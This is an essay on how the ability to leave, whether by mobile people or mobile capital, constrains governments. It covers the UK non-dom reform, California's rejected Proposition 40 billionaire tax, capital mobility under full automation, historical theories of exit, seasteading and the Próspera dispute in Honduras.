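The UK began a larger experiment in April 2025, when it ended a tax option for "non-doms", residents whose permanent home, or domicile, was abroad. They had been able to pay British tax on foreign income and gains only when they brought the money into the country (tax authority HMRC, *Statistical commentary on non-domiciled taxpayers in the UK*, 2024). About 37,800 people used this option in the year to April 2022. Under the new rules, new arrivals pay no British tax on foreign income for four years and then pay the same tax as other residents. Inheritance tax now also covers their overseas assets.

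Ministers expected some non-doms to leave. According to GB News' *Rachel Reeves EXPOSED*, the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, expected 25% of those with trusts and 10% of those without to go. The Centre for Economics and Business Research, a consultancy, calculated that the reform would lose money if more than 25% of the people who had used the old option left in the first full year.

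Much larger claims soon appeared in the press. Carey (2026), in *UK loses £120bn as super-wealthy flee*, mentions the steel magnate Lakshmi Mittal, who is worth more than £30 billion. But the government loses only the tax a departing billionaire would have paid, and his fortune is a poor measure of that. The best-known counts of departing millionaires come from Henley & Partners, and the Tax Justice Network published a rebuttal of them in June 2025. Bou Mansour, also writing for the network, complains in *HMRC data debunks UK non-dom exodus claims, FT reports* that news coverage often confuses millionaires with non-doms. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since Henley advises rich people on moving abroad and the network campaigns for higher taxes on wealth.

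Early official evidence suggested fewer departures than the headlines did. Bloomberg Tax's *Preliminary UK Tax Data Eases Worries of Non-Dom Exodus, FT Says* (2025) cites an August 2025 Financial Times report that HMRC's payroll records showed non-doms leaving at about the predicted rate. Payroll records are a weak test, because someone who lives on investments may not be on a payroll. That November, the Treasury raised its forecast of revenue from the reform by almost 20%, to £39.5 billion over several years, without explaining why, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Expects Bigger Non-Dom Tax Take Despite Billionaire Exodus* (2025).

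Jamie Young (2026), in *Non-dom tax take rose 9% to £13.6bn as numbers fell, HMRC says*, reports HMRC's latest figures, published on 30 July 2026. In the year to 5 April 2025, 73,400 people claimed non-dom status, only 0.5% fewer than the year before. About 9,000 dropped out of the group, compared with 11,200 a year earlier. The old rules ended the day after this period, so the figures show only that few people left early, although the government had announced the change a year in advance. Some newspapers nevertheless took them as evidence against an exodus.

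There is also no reliable count of those who have left since. An accountancy firm found that 69,000 people had sent HMRC the form for leaving the UK, up from 52,000, but London Loves Business' *Taxpayer's flee as almost 69,000 tell HMRC they are leaving* says this does not show tax was the reason. The form covers all kinds of leavers, though a minister told parliament in September 2025 that people outside the self-assessment system file it only to claim a refund, according to Parallel Parliament's *Taxation* (2025). Tax returns for the first year under the new rules are due in January 2027.

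Those returns may still come too early. The magazine Spear's surveyed tax advisers for *Is Britain's wealth exodus about to accelerate?*, and 30% believed that more than a quarter of former non-doms had left in the first year. Advisers earn fees from such moves, but one plausibly explained that clients had delayed leaving to restructure businesses and let children finish important school years. Clients who run businesses tend to prefer the United Arab Emirates, while those with family in Britain tend to choose Italy.

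However many rich people turn out to have left, the threat of leaving matters because a few people pay a large share of the tax. The top 1% of British taxpayers paid a third of all income tax and capital gains tax in 2023–24. Even so, Young reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has not ruled out taxing the wealth of the richest. Rich people can also spend money to fight such a plan, as opponents of California's proposed billionaire tax have done in 2026, some of them after arranging to leave.

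### What governments offer newcomers

When governments do compete for mobile people, they mostly change the terms for newcomers. Kleven and colleagues list eight European countries with special tax schemes for foreigners. As of 2020, Portugal charged them a flat 20% for ten years, Italy exempted half their income for five, and Denmark had cut its rate to 27% and extended the period to seven years. Britain's four-year exemption is similar. Agencies and law firms from Italy, Abu Dhabi and Cyprus have held events in London to attract people who dislike Britain's new rules.

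Mobile people do less to discipline governments on behalf of everyone else when governments can limit tax cuts to newcomers. When Carr's officials cut their tax to keep residents, the households that would never have moved also saved 3,000 a year. Those households would have saved nothing if the officials had offered the lower rate only to newcomers. Kleven and colleagues also found no clear sign of a race to the bottom in ordinary top tax rates, which stayed fairly flat for two or three decades after falling in the 1980s.

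Digital nomad visas extend this kind of offer to people who are comfortable but not rich. They let foreigners live in a country while working online for employers or clients elsewhere, usually if they earn above a set minimum. Suppose a programmer spends 30,000 a year in her host country, pays 5,000 of it in consumption taxes and costs the state 2,000 in services. The state gains 3,000 a year even without taxing her salary, and she does not take a local job.

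Such a visa gives her a better choice of places to live, but little influence over how any of them is governed. She usually cannot vote there, and the host can attract her with fast internet and a simple form without improving its courts or police. The minimum income is meant to keep out people who might cost the host money. If an AI system took over her programming work, she would fail the income test unless her savings or investments could replace her salary.

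Citizenship can matter as much as income in determining who can move. A French programmer can settle in Portugal without a visa because both countries belong to the European Union. A Nigerian programmer with the same salary needs permission, and a Nigerian farmer has little chance of getting it. The people most able to choose between jurisdictions are therefore those with money or rare skills, and citizens of countries whose neighbours admit them freely.

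### When income no longer comes from a job

Full automation would free people from having to live near their work, and the evidence on footballers suggests this could make them more mobile. Retired people are a closer comparison, since they already live without a job. Americans do move in retirement, often from cold, expensive states to warm, cheap ones, but taxes seem to have little to do with it. Marius Brülhart and Raphaël Parchet found that taxes on bequests had little effect on where Swiss retirees chose to live, and studies of American estate taxes found significant but modest effects. Moretti and Wilson's later work on the 400 richest Americans suggests the response may be larger among the very richest.

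Younger people without jobs might move more readily than retirees, who have usually spent decades putting down roots. They would still need another country's permission to settle, and parents, friends and a first language would still tie them to home. Even very well-paid citizens respond little to tax differences, which suggests that such ties keep people in place when they could save a great deal by leaving. Automation would probably increase movement most where people already cross borders freely, as they do between American states.

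Almost all of this research concerns people who pay a lot of tax. In a state that taxes machines and pays everyone a basic income, most residents would pay little tax, so they would compare countries by the payments and services each offers. Kleven and colleagues say there is very little conclusive evidence on whether people with low incomes move for better benefits. If they did move, the government they left would save money, and the countries with the most generous payments would have the strongest reason to keep them out.

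## The power of mobile capital over governments

A government funded by taxes on machines could lose most of its residents without losing revenue, but it would still have to worry about the machines' owners, many of whom can hurt it by moving their money without emigrating. Writers have long asked whether this benefits everyone else, and the first to do so were optimistic.

### Property that kings could not seize

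Hirschman's *The Passions and the Interests* (1977) collects arguments made for capitalism before it triumphed. In 1748, Montesquieu gave much of the credit for better government to the bill of exchange, a written order that let merchants make payments in distant cities without carrying coin. A king could seize a warehouse or a chest of silver, but a merchant could hide a claim on a foreign banker and send it anywhere. Montesquieu thought that kings then found robbery no longer profitable and governed more sensibly than they would otherwise have chosen to.

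The Scottish economist James Steuart made a related argument in 1767. He called the modern economy a "bridle" on despotism, because it was so intricate that a ruler who meddled with it would damage his own revenue. This restraint does not really depend on exit, since meddling would damage the economy even if nobody could move their capital abroad.

Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien argued in 1985 that movable wealth also won its owners a say in government. Suppose a king can tax farmland as he pleases, but merchants hide their goods or ship them elsewhere whenever he raises the duty. He may do better to ask the merchants what they would willingly pay for, such as a safer sea route, and provide it in return. In Bates and Lien's model, a ruler who wants revenue gives the most weight to the people whose taxable property shrinks most when taxes rise. The ability to leave strengthens the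 merchants' voice, but a farm labourer with nothing to hide or ship gains no influence.

### Punishment without a conspiracy

The political scientist Charles Lindblom took a much darker view in *The Market as Prison* (1982). Governments in market economies need businesses to invest and hire, but cannot order them to. If a reform makes business less profitable, firms invest less, people lose their jobs and voters blame the government, so politicians learn to avoid such reforms. Nobody has to organise or intend this punishment, because each firm is only protecting its own profits. Owners can therefore influence policy without lobbying, simply because they can invest elsewhere. This influence is called the structural power of capital. In a fully automated economy, lower investment could not cause unemployment, but the state would still lose the revenue that paid for its residents' basic income.

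Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein modeled this logic mathematically in 1988 and found that much depends on timing. Suppose a government taxes profits at 40% when owners take them out to spend, and exempts whatever they reinvest. An owner with 100 in profit can take it out now and keep 60. If she invests it at 10% and takes out 110 next year, she keeps 66. Waiting earns her 10%, just as it would without the tax, so the tax gives her no reason to invest less. Przeworski and Wallerstein concluded that, once such a tax is in force, almost any division of consumption between workers and shareholders is compatible with continued private investment.

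If the owner expects the tax to start next year, she can take out 100 now or 66 once it starts, so she stops investing. A proposed reform can therefore reduce investment before the government has collected anything, and even if the reform never passes. An owner who can send her money abroad has another way to avoid the tax, unless the government treats the transfer as spending and collects its 40% before the money leaves.

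### The tax rate that raises the most

The formula for the best tax rate on mobile high earners also applies to capital, with *e* now the elasticity of the tax base to the share its owners keep. If *t* is the tax rate and the base would be *B* without any tax, revenue is

*t* × *B* × (1 − *t*)^*e*

This is highest when 1 − *t* = *e* × *t*, which gives the same result as before:

*t* = 1 / (1 + *e*)

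Consider a state with a million adults, whose machines would earn 100 billion a year if it did not tax them.

| Elasticity | Rate that raises the most | Machine income that remains | Revenue | Revenue per adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 58 billion | 38 billion | 38,000 |
| 4 | 20% | 41 billion | 8 billion | 8,000 |

If the elasticity is 0.5, the state can easily pay everyone a basic income of 20,000, but if it is 4, no tax rate would raise enough money for it, however the residents voted. The elasticity also depends on other countries' tax rates, which is why some governments want a global minimum tax.

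### Why automation might make capital harder to hold

Capital already tends to be more mobile than people, since an investor in Chicago can pay for a factory in Vietnam without leaving home. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives three reasons why full automation would make capital even more mobile.

Owners usually let a factory wear out and build the next one elsewhere rather than move it, so capital shifts between countries faster when it grows and wears out faster. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal holdings in two countries who responds to a tax rise in one country by putting all new investment into the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after about a decade. If capital earns 100%, as it might when robots build robots, a year is enough.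 Rapid technological progress would also make old equipment obsolete sooner.

Factories today need workers, often skilled ones, which ties them to places where such people live. Robots could run a factory where nobody lives. New technology might even let machines work in international waters or in space, outside every country's jurisdiction.

Trammell and Patel worry more about tax havens. Havens have small economies today because they have few people, so bigger countries can punish them without much harm to their own economies. If growth came from capital alone, the country that attracted the most capital might outgrow the rest of the world combined. It could then threaten any country that tried to sanction it. Trammell and Patel's only answer is a "tenuous hope" that AI will help governments make and keep agreements.

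This argument holds only if machines work about equally well in many places, and for now they do not. Trammell and Patel themselves note that American firms are building data centres in the Gulf because of its oil. Suppose a data centre earns 100 million a year in Carr, where power is cheap, and would earn 80 million in the next best place. Carr can tax it up to 20 million more than its rival does before the owner gains by moving. Trammell and Patel reply that land and other natural resources receive only about 5% of world income, too little to pay for much redistribution. They expect that share to rise once robot factories and solar panels begin to fill the available land, though perhaps not for a long time.

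A haven would also need chips, which a handful of companies in a few countries make. The United States has already restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and chip-making countries could similarly deny them to a haven while it was still small. They would lose this leverage once the haven could make its own chips.

Owners also have to consider security. Machines on a platform at sea are untaxed, but no navy protects them. If nobody can sanction a haven, nobody can force it to keep its promises to investors either, and it could raise taxes once the machines had arrived. The prospect of losing new investment may be enough to deter it while it is growing. An owner with a trillion dollars to invest might still prefer a country with higher taxes whose government has a long record of obeying the courts.

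Automation would probably make capital more mobile eventually, but governments that control electricity, chips and safe territory have considerable leverage at the start.

### California's billionaire tax

In November 2026, California voted on Proposition 40, a test of how far the rich could use the threat of leaving. The measure, sponsored by a healthcare workers' union, would have imposed a one-time tax of 5% on billionaires' worldwide wealth, payable over five years. It exempted directly held real estate and most pension assets. Most of the revenue would have replaced federal funding cut from health care for people on low incomes.

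The union's allies designed the tax to be hard to escape. It applied to anyone living in California on 1 January 2026, ten months before the vote. The final text appeared only in late November 2025, so a billionaire who waited to read it had about five weeks to become a resident of another state.

Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026), in *California Billionaires*, estimated that the tax would raise $104 billion. They applied the 5% rate to the $2.3 trillion that *Forbes* magazine attributed to 250 Californians in July 2026, and assumed that the state would lose a tenth of the money to avoidance and evasion. Joshua Rauh, Benjamin Jaros and colleagues at the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning research centre at Stanford University, at first estimated $40 billion. They explain the difference in Liberty Lens' *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act*. After they removed people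 who had left long before, such as Oracle's Larry Ellison, and excluded homes, the full 5% came to about $94 billion. Removing six billionaires who had publicly announced their departure before the deadline reduced it to $67.5 billion. Rauh and Jaros then used studies of European wealth taxes to estimate how many others had left quietly. They later lowered their estimate to about $30 billion, according to CBS News' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire wealth tax*.

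Much of the disagreement concerned a few people. The six departures accounted for $536 billion, nearly 30% of the total wealth the tax would have reached, and the Google founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin alone owned almost a quarter of that total. Under Californian law, people count as having left only once they have cut most of their personal and business ties to the state. Boll and colleagues thought Page might have done this but doubted that Brin had, since he reportedly spent half his time in California and still worked at Google's parent company there. Boll and colleagues' estimate fell to $89 billion if Page and three others had left in time. The tax failed, so no court will have to decide who had moved.

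The two teams also disagreed about the income tax that departing billionaires would stop paying. Rauh and Jaros estimated that billionaires pay $3.3 to $5.8 billion a year, while Boll and colleagues estimated about $3 billion, or 0.2% of the billionaires' wealth. Rauh and Jaros's assumption that the losses from departures would be permanent matters far more than this difference. At the 1.5% discount rate that Boll and colleagues attribute to them, losing $1 billion a year forever is equivalent to losing $67 billion today, while losing it for five years is equivalent to losing less than $5 billion. Assuming permanent losses, the first version of the Hoover study found that the tax would leave California about $25 billion worse off.

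Boll and colleagues object that nobody gains by staying away forever because of a one-time tax. People would stay away only if they expected more wealth taxes, and those would raise money too. Rauh and Jaros answer that Proposition 40 would have permanently removed the state constitution's 0.4% cap on such taxes, so billionaires had good reason to expect more. Both sides could be partly right under Przeworski and Wallerstein's model. Fear of a tax can drive wealth away even if the tax never comes, but the fear ought to fade if many years pass without one. Neither team is neutral, since Saez advised the initiative's drafters without pay and Rauh and Jaros argued publicly against it.

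Boll and colleagues also consider an annual wealth tax. They measure mobility by *s*, the percentage of the tax base that leaves for each percentage point of tax, and the rate that raises the most revenue is 1/*s*. Swiss and Spanish studies put *s* at roughly 10, which implies a tax of 10% of wealth every year. That rate falls to 3.8% once Boll and colleagues allow for the way a yearly tax gradually shrinks large fortunes. Both figures are guesses, because the studies covered far lower tax rates and followed millionaires instead of billionaires. Boll and colleagues' estimate that a 1% tax would lose about 12 cents of each dollar to departures is more believable.

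California can also keep taxing a billionaire's company after the billionaire leaves. The state taxes a company's profits according to its sales to Californian customers, and it taxes buildings where they stand. If Brin moves to Nevada, Google's Californian offices and customers stay behind. Investors did not avoid the state while the tax was pending. Californian start-ups received 48% of American start-up investment on average between 2006 and 2024, 60% in 2025 and 82% in the first half of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI account for most of the increase, so these figures don't measure how many founders of smaller companies went elsewhere. Still, an owner's threat to move house seems much weaker than a threat to move the business.

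### How the tax lost

Brin publicly moved out of California and gave $102 million to the campaign against the tax. Wealthy opponents together gave $378.4 million, while the campaign in favour raised $33.5 million, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax*. Opponents also proposed rival measures, and because of this competition the union had to spend most of its available money on collecting signatures to get its own measure on the ballot, as Hindustan Times' *California voters pass ban on wealth taxes* explains. At least one billionaire, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, supported the tax.

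Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, also opposed Proposition 40 and warned that it would drive rich people and their income tax out of California. In June the union offered to cut the rate to 2%, but the two sides could not agree, according to an Associated Press report on WFTV. Voters rejected the measure by 52.8% to 47.2%.

They also narrowly passed Proposition 42, one of the rival measures. It bans new taxes on personal property other than real estate, including financial assets, business interests and intellectual property (Los Angeles Times, *Voters pass Proposition 42, barring new taxes on personal assets*, 2026). Billionaires supplied most of its $159 million in funding, and the campaign presented it as protection for ordinary people's pensions, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (2026). Voters can repeal it, and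 the union may try again in 2028. But Proposition 42 also bars retroactive taxes except in a declared emergency. If voters lifted only the ban on taxing assets, billionaires would have notice of any new wealth tax and time to leave before it applied.

It is hard to tell how much of this was structural power and how much was ordinary campaigning. The Los Angeles Times' *California nixed a billionaire tax* (2026) argues that opposition from leading Democrats and some unions mattered more than campaign spending, because it made moderate voters comfortable voting no. Elon Musk spent $224 million in Texas in the same election, and his side lost. But Newsom argued against the tax largely on the grounds that billionaires might leave, so their ability to leave influenced the vote even if their advertisements did not.

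Similar warnings did not persuade most voters elsewhere. Washington State, which had no personal income tax, had passed a 9.9% tax on income above $1 million, due to start in 2028. The hedge fund manager who led the campaign to repeal it told a newspaper that he probably knew 50 very rich people who had left (The New Republic, *Washington State Votes to Keep Making Millionaires Pay Their Share*). Voters kept the tax by 58% to 42%. In Colorado, 51.4% voted to replace a flat income tax with rates that rise with income, over the objections of business groups (HPPR, *Colorado voters approve Amendment 87, imposing higher income taxes on top earners*, 2026). The top rate will be 8.4%, up from a flat 4.4%. California's voters made higher income tax rates on the top 2% permanent. North Carolina and Iowa, however, made income tax rises more difficult (Marsden, *5 states vote for major changes to income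 tax*, 2026).

The taxes that passed were on income, and opponents spent much less against them. Washington's governor and main unions also supported the tax there. The threat to leave therefore seems to work best when a tax is large and new, and when politicians voters trust repeat the threat. Washington will not collect anything until 2029, so it is too early to know whether its voters were right to discount the warnings.

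### Whose interests the threat protects

Owners of mobile capital and ordinary citizens want some of the same things. Both are safer if the government cannot seize property at will, judges can rule against officials and the currency holds its value. A ruler who stops confiscating businesses for fear of losing investors may also spare a shopkeeper who could never move hers. Montesquieu had this kind of restraint in mind.

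A government may be able to protect investors without protecting other residents. Dubai's financial district has its own English-language commercial courts, separate from those that most residents use. Investors who have such a court have little reason to care how the police treat everyone else.

The interests of capital owners and other residents conflict over redistribution. Hirschman pointed out in 1978 that capital flight, which had once restrained arbitrary rulers, often hurt governments that tried to tax the privileged or carry out social reforms. Automation would probably worsen this conflict. The owner of an automated factory would not need the educated workers who once gave industrialists a reason to support public schools, and the taxes on her machines might be all that other residents have to live on.

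Suppose Carr's data centre pays 5 million a year in tax, of which officials steal 2 million and spend 3 million on benefits for the town's households. The owner threatens to move unless her bill falls to 3 million. The officials can stop stealing, or they can keep taking 2 million and cut the benefits to 1 million. The owner saves the same amount either way, so her threat gives them no reason to stop stealing rather than cut benefits. The households can make the officials stop stealing only if they can vote them out.

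## Where the alternatives come from

If the households in Carr can't vote out the officials who steal from them, they can still move, but only to a jurisdiction that will admit them. International law recognises a right to leave any country but not a right to enter another, so nearly everyone who leaves depends on a government that has no obligation to admit them.

### Existing states

The world has about 200 states, but an ordinary person can settle in very few of them. Henley & Partners ranks passports by how many destinations their holders can enter without arranging a visa first, with scores from about 25 for Afghanistan to more than 190 for Singapore. Even the low scores overstate where holders can settle, because they count visits, which are usually limited to 90 days. In 2021, Gallup found that about 16% of the world's adults, nearly 900 million people, would like to move to another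 country permanently. The United Nations counted 304 million international migrants in 2024, or 3.7% of the world's population. The gap between these numbers is only a rough sign of how many people governments keep out, because people can tell a pollster they would like to move without having to act on it.

When governments choose among strangers, they mostly look for useful workers. Canada scores many applicants on education, language and work experience, which together give a rough estimate of their future earnings. Full automation would make that estimate worthless. Some other immigration routes don't depend on labour. Relatives of existing residents make up around two-fifths of permanent migrants to OECD countries, and the 1951 Refugee Convention forbids governments to send refugees back to persecution. But a shopkeeper whose licensing officials demand bribes usually isn't a refugee,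 and if she has no family abroad, she would have to offer money.

If the state that taxes machines also paid its basic income to 100,000 newcomers, it would have to spread the same 20 billion over 1.1 million adults, and each payment would drop from 20,000 to about 18,200. The government could instead admit a newcomer without paying her the basic income. She would cost it only the 5,000 a year it spends on her services. With a 15% tax on purchases, she would cover that by spending a little over 33,000 a year of her own money. The Gulf monarchies already admit foreigners on similar terms, but they do so because they want their labour.

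Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago in the Arctic with about 2,500 residents, is about as close as any place comes to open immigration. Nobody needs a visa or residence permit to live there, but the governor can send away people who can't support themselves, and employers control much of the housing.

Automation might also give people more reason to move. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because imported equipment and know-how made their workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop once machines can replace labour, leaving each country's income per person roughly proportional to the capital per person it started with. Someone born in a country with little capital would then gain more by leaving than she would today, but would have less to offer the country she moved to.

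On the other hand, supporting immigrants could become very cheap. If machines brought a state 2 million a year per adult, supporting one newcomer for every ten citizens at 25,000 each would take about 0.1% of its revenue. This is the best reason to hope that borders would open. But rich countries can already afford to admit many more people than they do, and voters object to immigration for reasons other than its cost, so more wealth alone probably won't open borders.

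### Open land

For most of history, people could also go where no government ruled. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro argued in *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970) that states first arose where this was impossible. In the Amazon basin, a village that lost a war could move away and clear another patch of forest, so villages fought for centuries without any of them ruling the rest. The farmers of coastal Peru lived in narrow valleys between mountains, desert and the sea. Once the valleys filled up, the losers of a war had to stay and pay tribute to the winners.

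Blocked escape is probably not the only reason early governments formed. In 2023, Robert Allen, Mattia Bertazzini and Leander Heldring studied ancient southern Iraq, where rivers sometimes changed course and left farmland dry. Governments tended to form in the places the river had left, and people there dug public canals. This fits the idea that farmers needed someone to organise irrigation better than the idea that conquerors trapped the people they defeated.

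The economist Evsey Domar concluded, also in 1970, that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can never all exist together, although any two can. Suppose a family can grow 100 sacks of grain a year on free land. A landowner with equally good fields has to let the family keep 100 sacks, or it will leave, so he earns nothing from owning his fields. He can live without working only if somebody ties the family to his estate or the free land runs out. When Russia's conquests opened up new land in the sixteenth century, peasants moved there, and over the following decades the state bound peasants to their lords.

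Domar admitted that the ratio of land to people does not fully explain serfdom. The Black Death made labour scarce in England, yet serfdom kept declining there. Lords also need a government able and willing to hold peasants in place.

His argument depends on the lord wanting the family's labour. If the lord has machines that farm just as well, he can live in idleness while the land and the peasants are both free, so all three can exist together after all. The family benefits because he has no motive to enserf it, but he also has no reason to offer it better terms. It could still leave for open land, but that would put no pressure on him.

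The political scientist James Scott described a similar dependence in *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009). The rice-growing kingdoms of Southeast Asia were short of people and often went to war to capture them. Many of their subjects fled taxes and conscription for the hills, where armies moved slowly, and planted crops such as cassava that a tax collector could not easily find or carry off. Scott thought the risk of losing their workforce limited what kings could demand. Historians including Victor Lieberman have objected that far fewer hill people descended from runaways than Scott supposed. Scott also thought the hills had largely stopped being a refuge after 1945, as roads, aircraft and telephones reached them. An automated state could search the hills even more easily, though it might have little reason to if it no longer needed the runaways' labour.

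Land is not especially scarce today. Trammell and Patel point out that the price of the median American house buys over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. But the buyer still lives under the laws of Montana and the United States. Existing countries claim nearly all habitable land, which leaves the sea and space as places to found new ones.

### The sea and space

Under the law of the sea, a coastal state is sovereign out to 12 nautical miles and controls artificial islands out to 200. Any state may build in the waters beyond that, though none may claim them. A platform built there is not a country and has no territorial waters of its own, and any navy may board a ship that flies no state's flag. People who want to live at sea undisturbed therefore need a state to register their vessel, and that state's laws then apply on board.

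States compete to register ships. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register well over a third of the world's shipping by tonnage, partly because they regulate and tax it lightly. However, the shipowner chooses the flag, and the crew has to accept the rules that come with it.

In 2019, Chad Elwartowski, an American, tried living with his partner in a small floating house off Phuket, at a spot they believed was outside Thailand's territorial waters. Thai officials accused them of threatening the country's sovereignty, an offence that can carry the death penalty. The couple fled and the navy took the house away.

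Space offers less legal freedom than the high seas. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory there, but a state that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it and the people in it. States must also supervise what their companies do in space. A settler on Mars would be unusually easy to rule because, as the astrobiologist Charles Cockell has argued, someone who depends on others for air cannot simply leave.

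### Starting a new government

Anyone who dislikes the bread in her town can open a bakery, and existing bakers know they could face a new competitor. Starting a government is far harder. In a talk reported in the Adam Smith Institute's *Patri Friedman*, the founder of the seasteading movement said that "you need to win a war an election or a revolution". Seasteading means building permanent, self-governing communities on the ocean.

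In *Seasteading*, Friedman and Taylor (2012) argue that reformers who want better rules through competition between governments are stuck, because they try to increase competition by changing rules that present governments control and have little reason to change. Friedman and Taylor propose changing the technology instead. If ocean settlement became cheap enough, people could set up new governments without anyone's permission. Residents could also detach their homes and tow them elsewhere, so a bad government would gradually lose its people and disappear without bloodshed.

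Houses that can be towed away would answer much of Caplan's objection about land, because an owner who leaves would not have to sell hers at a loss.

Lee (2010) argues in *The Problem with Seasteading* that this misunderstands where governments get their power. In his view, people stay because they want lasting ties with other people, and those who live close together for a long time need some way to settle disputes. The residents of a floating city would be no keener to rearrange it than people in Brooklyn would be to rearrange Brooklyn. Their government might even be stronger than New York's, because unhappy New Yorkers can move to nearby New Jersey. Lee's point fits the evidence that even very well-paid citizens seldom move for lower taxes. A movable house makes it easier for a household with few friends nearby to leave, but it helps much less when a household's whole life is in the neighbourhood.

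Most attempts have therefore stayed on land and asked a government for permission. The economist Paul Romer proposed charter cities in 2009. A poor country would set aside empty land for a new city with better rules, and a well-governed foreign country could help run it. People would choose to move in, so nobody would have the new rules forced on them. Honduras took up a version of the idea.

### Próspera

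The Honduran Congress first created special regions in 2011. Romer withdrew from the project in 2012, complaining of a lack of transparency, and the Supreme Court struck down the law that October. Congress tried again in 2013, amending the constitution to allow zones known as ZEDEs, which could make many of their own rules but remained under national law on matters such as defence, elections and foreign relations. ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between states and foreign investors, recounts this history in its *Decision on Preliminary Objections Under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025).

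In December 2017, Honduras Próspera, a Delaware company, applied to open a zone on the Caribbean island of Roatán, where it had secured rights to 188 acres. The committee that oversaw the zones approved the application the same day. Próspera's charter offered low taxes and a bill of rights, and provided for its own police, prosecutors and prisons.

Honduras Próspera planned to make money by developing land and charging residents a fee for governing them, according to its *Claimants’ Memorial* (2025), which gives the company's side of the later lawsuit. A government funded this way has good reason to want residents who can afford the fee, but in an automated economy most people might not be able to pay it.

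Residents of such a city also need a remedy when the company treats them badly. Mondaq's *Arbitration In Próspera* explains that complaints against Próspera and its officers go to private arbitration unless a contract provides otherwise. The default arbitration centre is a company that Honduras Próspera founded with several American judges and legal scholars. Its arbitrators may be fair, but a resident in a dispute with Próspera would have more reason to trust a court that Próspera had not helped set up.

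In November 2021, Hondurans elected Xiomara Castro, a left-wing opponent of the zones, as president. Congress repealed the ZEDE law in April 2022. It also voted to remove the zones from the constitution, but that amendment never took effect. On 20 September 2024, the Supreme Court declared the whole framework unconstitutional, although it had upheld it in 2014. The ruling was unanimous, and the justices voted eight to seven to make it retroactive, according to El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras*.

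Fernando García Rodríguez, who was Castro's commissioner against the zones, calls Próspera an attempt to build a state within a state and "un experimento político" to see whether the state can be eliminated (la diaria's *Próspera*). The company says that Castro's allies had stacked the court, and that only 3% of Castro's voters gave the zones as a main reason for their choice. Even if that figure is right, it does not show that Hondurans wanted the zones, since people can oppose a policy without basing their vote on it.

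Próspera's investors had expected trouble of this kind, and in 2021 the company signed an agreement with the zone's top official that promised stable law until 2064, or for ten years after a repeal if that came sooner. Honduras denies that the agreement binds it. In December 2022, the company took Honduras to arbitration at ICSID, relying on the agreement and on CAFTA-DR, a trade treaty between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. It first sought as much as $10.7 billion but had reduced the claim to $1.6 billion by January 2026 (Simson 2026, *US Property Developer Now Seeking $1.6B From Honduras*).

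Honduras replied that the company should have tried Honduran courts first. The arbitrators rejected this in February 2025. The treaty makes investors give up local lawsuits before starting arbitration, so Honduras could not also require them to finish those lawsuits. Honduras then asked for a separate hearing on further objections, including a claim that Próspera had never been lawfully established. ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026) refused that request on 19 March, partly because the case had already lasted three years. The arbitrators have not yet decided whether Honduras owes anything.

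Castro's government had withdrawn from ICSID in August 2024, but this case and the others against Honduras continued. Her conservative successor, Nasry Asfura, signed the ICSID convention again in March 2026, and membership was due to resume on 16 August, with 14 claims against the country pending (La Prensa's *Conciliación, una opción para Honduras ante las demandas millonarias en el Ciadi* (2026)). IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) reports that Indigenous and human rights groups opposed the return because they think the system favours foreign capital over collective rights.

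A friendlier president has not restored the zones. Firms in them still operate, but without the legal framework that attracted them. At its peak, Próspera had about 600 registered firms and 3,500 jobs, according to its chief executive, Erick Brimen, in La Prensa's *El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal*. On 15 September 2026, Próspera swore in its own "civil prosecutor", whose duties include the forced collection of taxes. In response, the Honduran attorney general's office filed a criminal complaint accusing the prosecutor and the official who swore him in of treason and usurping public functions (El Heraldo's *PGR acusa a dos figuras de ZEDE Próspera por traición*). The next day, the company proposed talks and offered to attract more than $1 billion in investment if Honduras let it operate (El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia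 de la PGR*, 2026). The attorney general says he is willing to listen but has to enforce the ruling.

This history fits Friedman and Taylor's catch-22. One Honduran Congress changed the rules to allow Próspera, and a later one changed them back. A treaty can make it expensive for a government to break its promise, but the money would go to the investors. A Honduran who moved to Roatán for its courts or a job has no claim of her own under CAFTA-DR.

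The Honduran Congress justified zones such as Próspera mainly by the jobs they would create, and at least 90% of Próspera's workers had to be Honduran. Automation would weaken that argument. A city that used robots instead of workers would have to offer its host country something else, such as a share of its revenue.

### Government without territory

In 1860, the Belgian botanist and economist Paul Émile de Puydt proposed that people should be able to change governments without the trouble of moving, an idea he called panarchy. Catholics and Protestants could live on the same street and belong to different churches, and he saw no reason why monarchists and republicans could not live on the same street under different governments.

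Under panarchy, people could change governments without selling a house or leaving a job. Every municipality would have an office for political membership, where people who wanted to switch would fill in a form naming the government they preferred. After a period of notice, they would pay its taxes and live under its laws, even if their neighbours belonged to another government. This would remove most of the ties that keep dissatisfied people where they are.

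The Swiss-based economists Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger suggested a more modest version in the 1990s, with a separate government for each service. One might run schools across six towns, while another managed a river that passed through three of them. They called these functional, overlapping and competing jurisdictions. Each would have its own power to tax, and its members would elect its leaders. Individuals could sometimes join or leave on their own, but often a whole municipality would vote to do so. It might have to pay a fee to leave, to discourage it from going just after others had built something for it. Switzerland already has separate school communes, and the United States has thousands of special districts for services such as water and fire protection.

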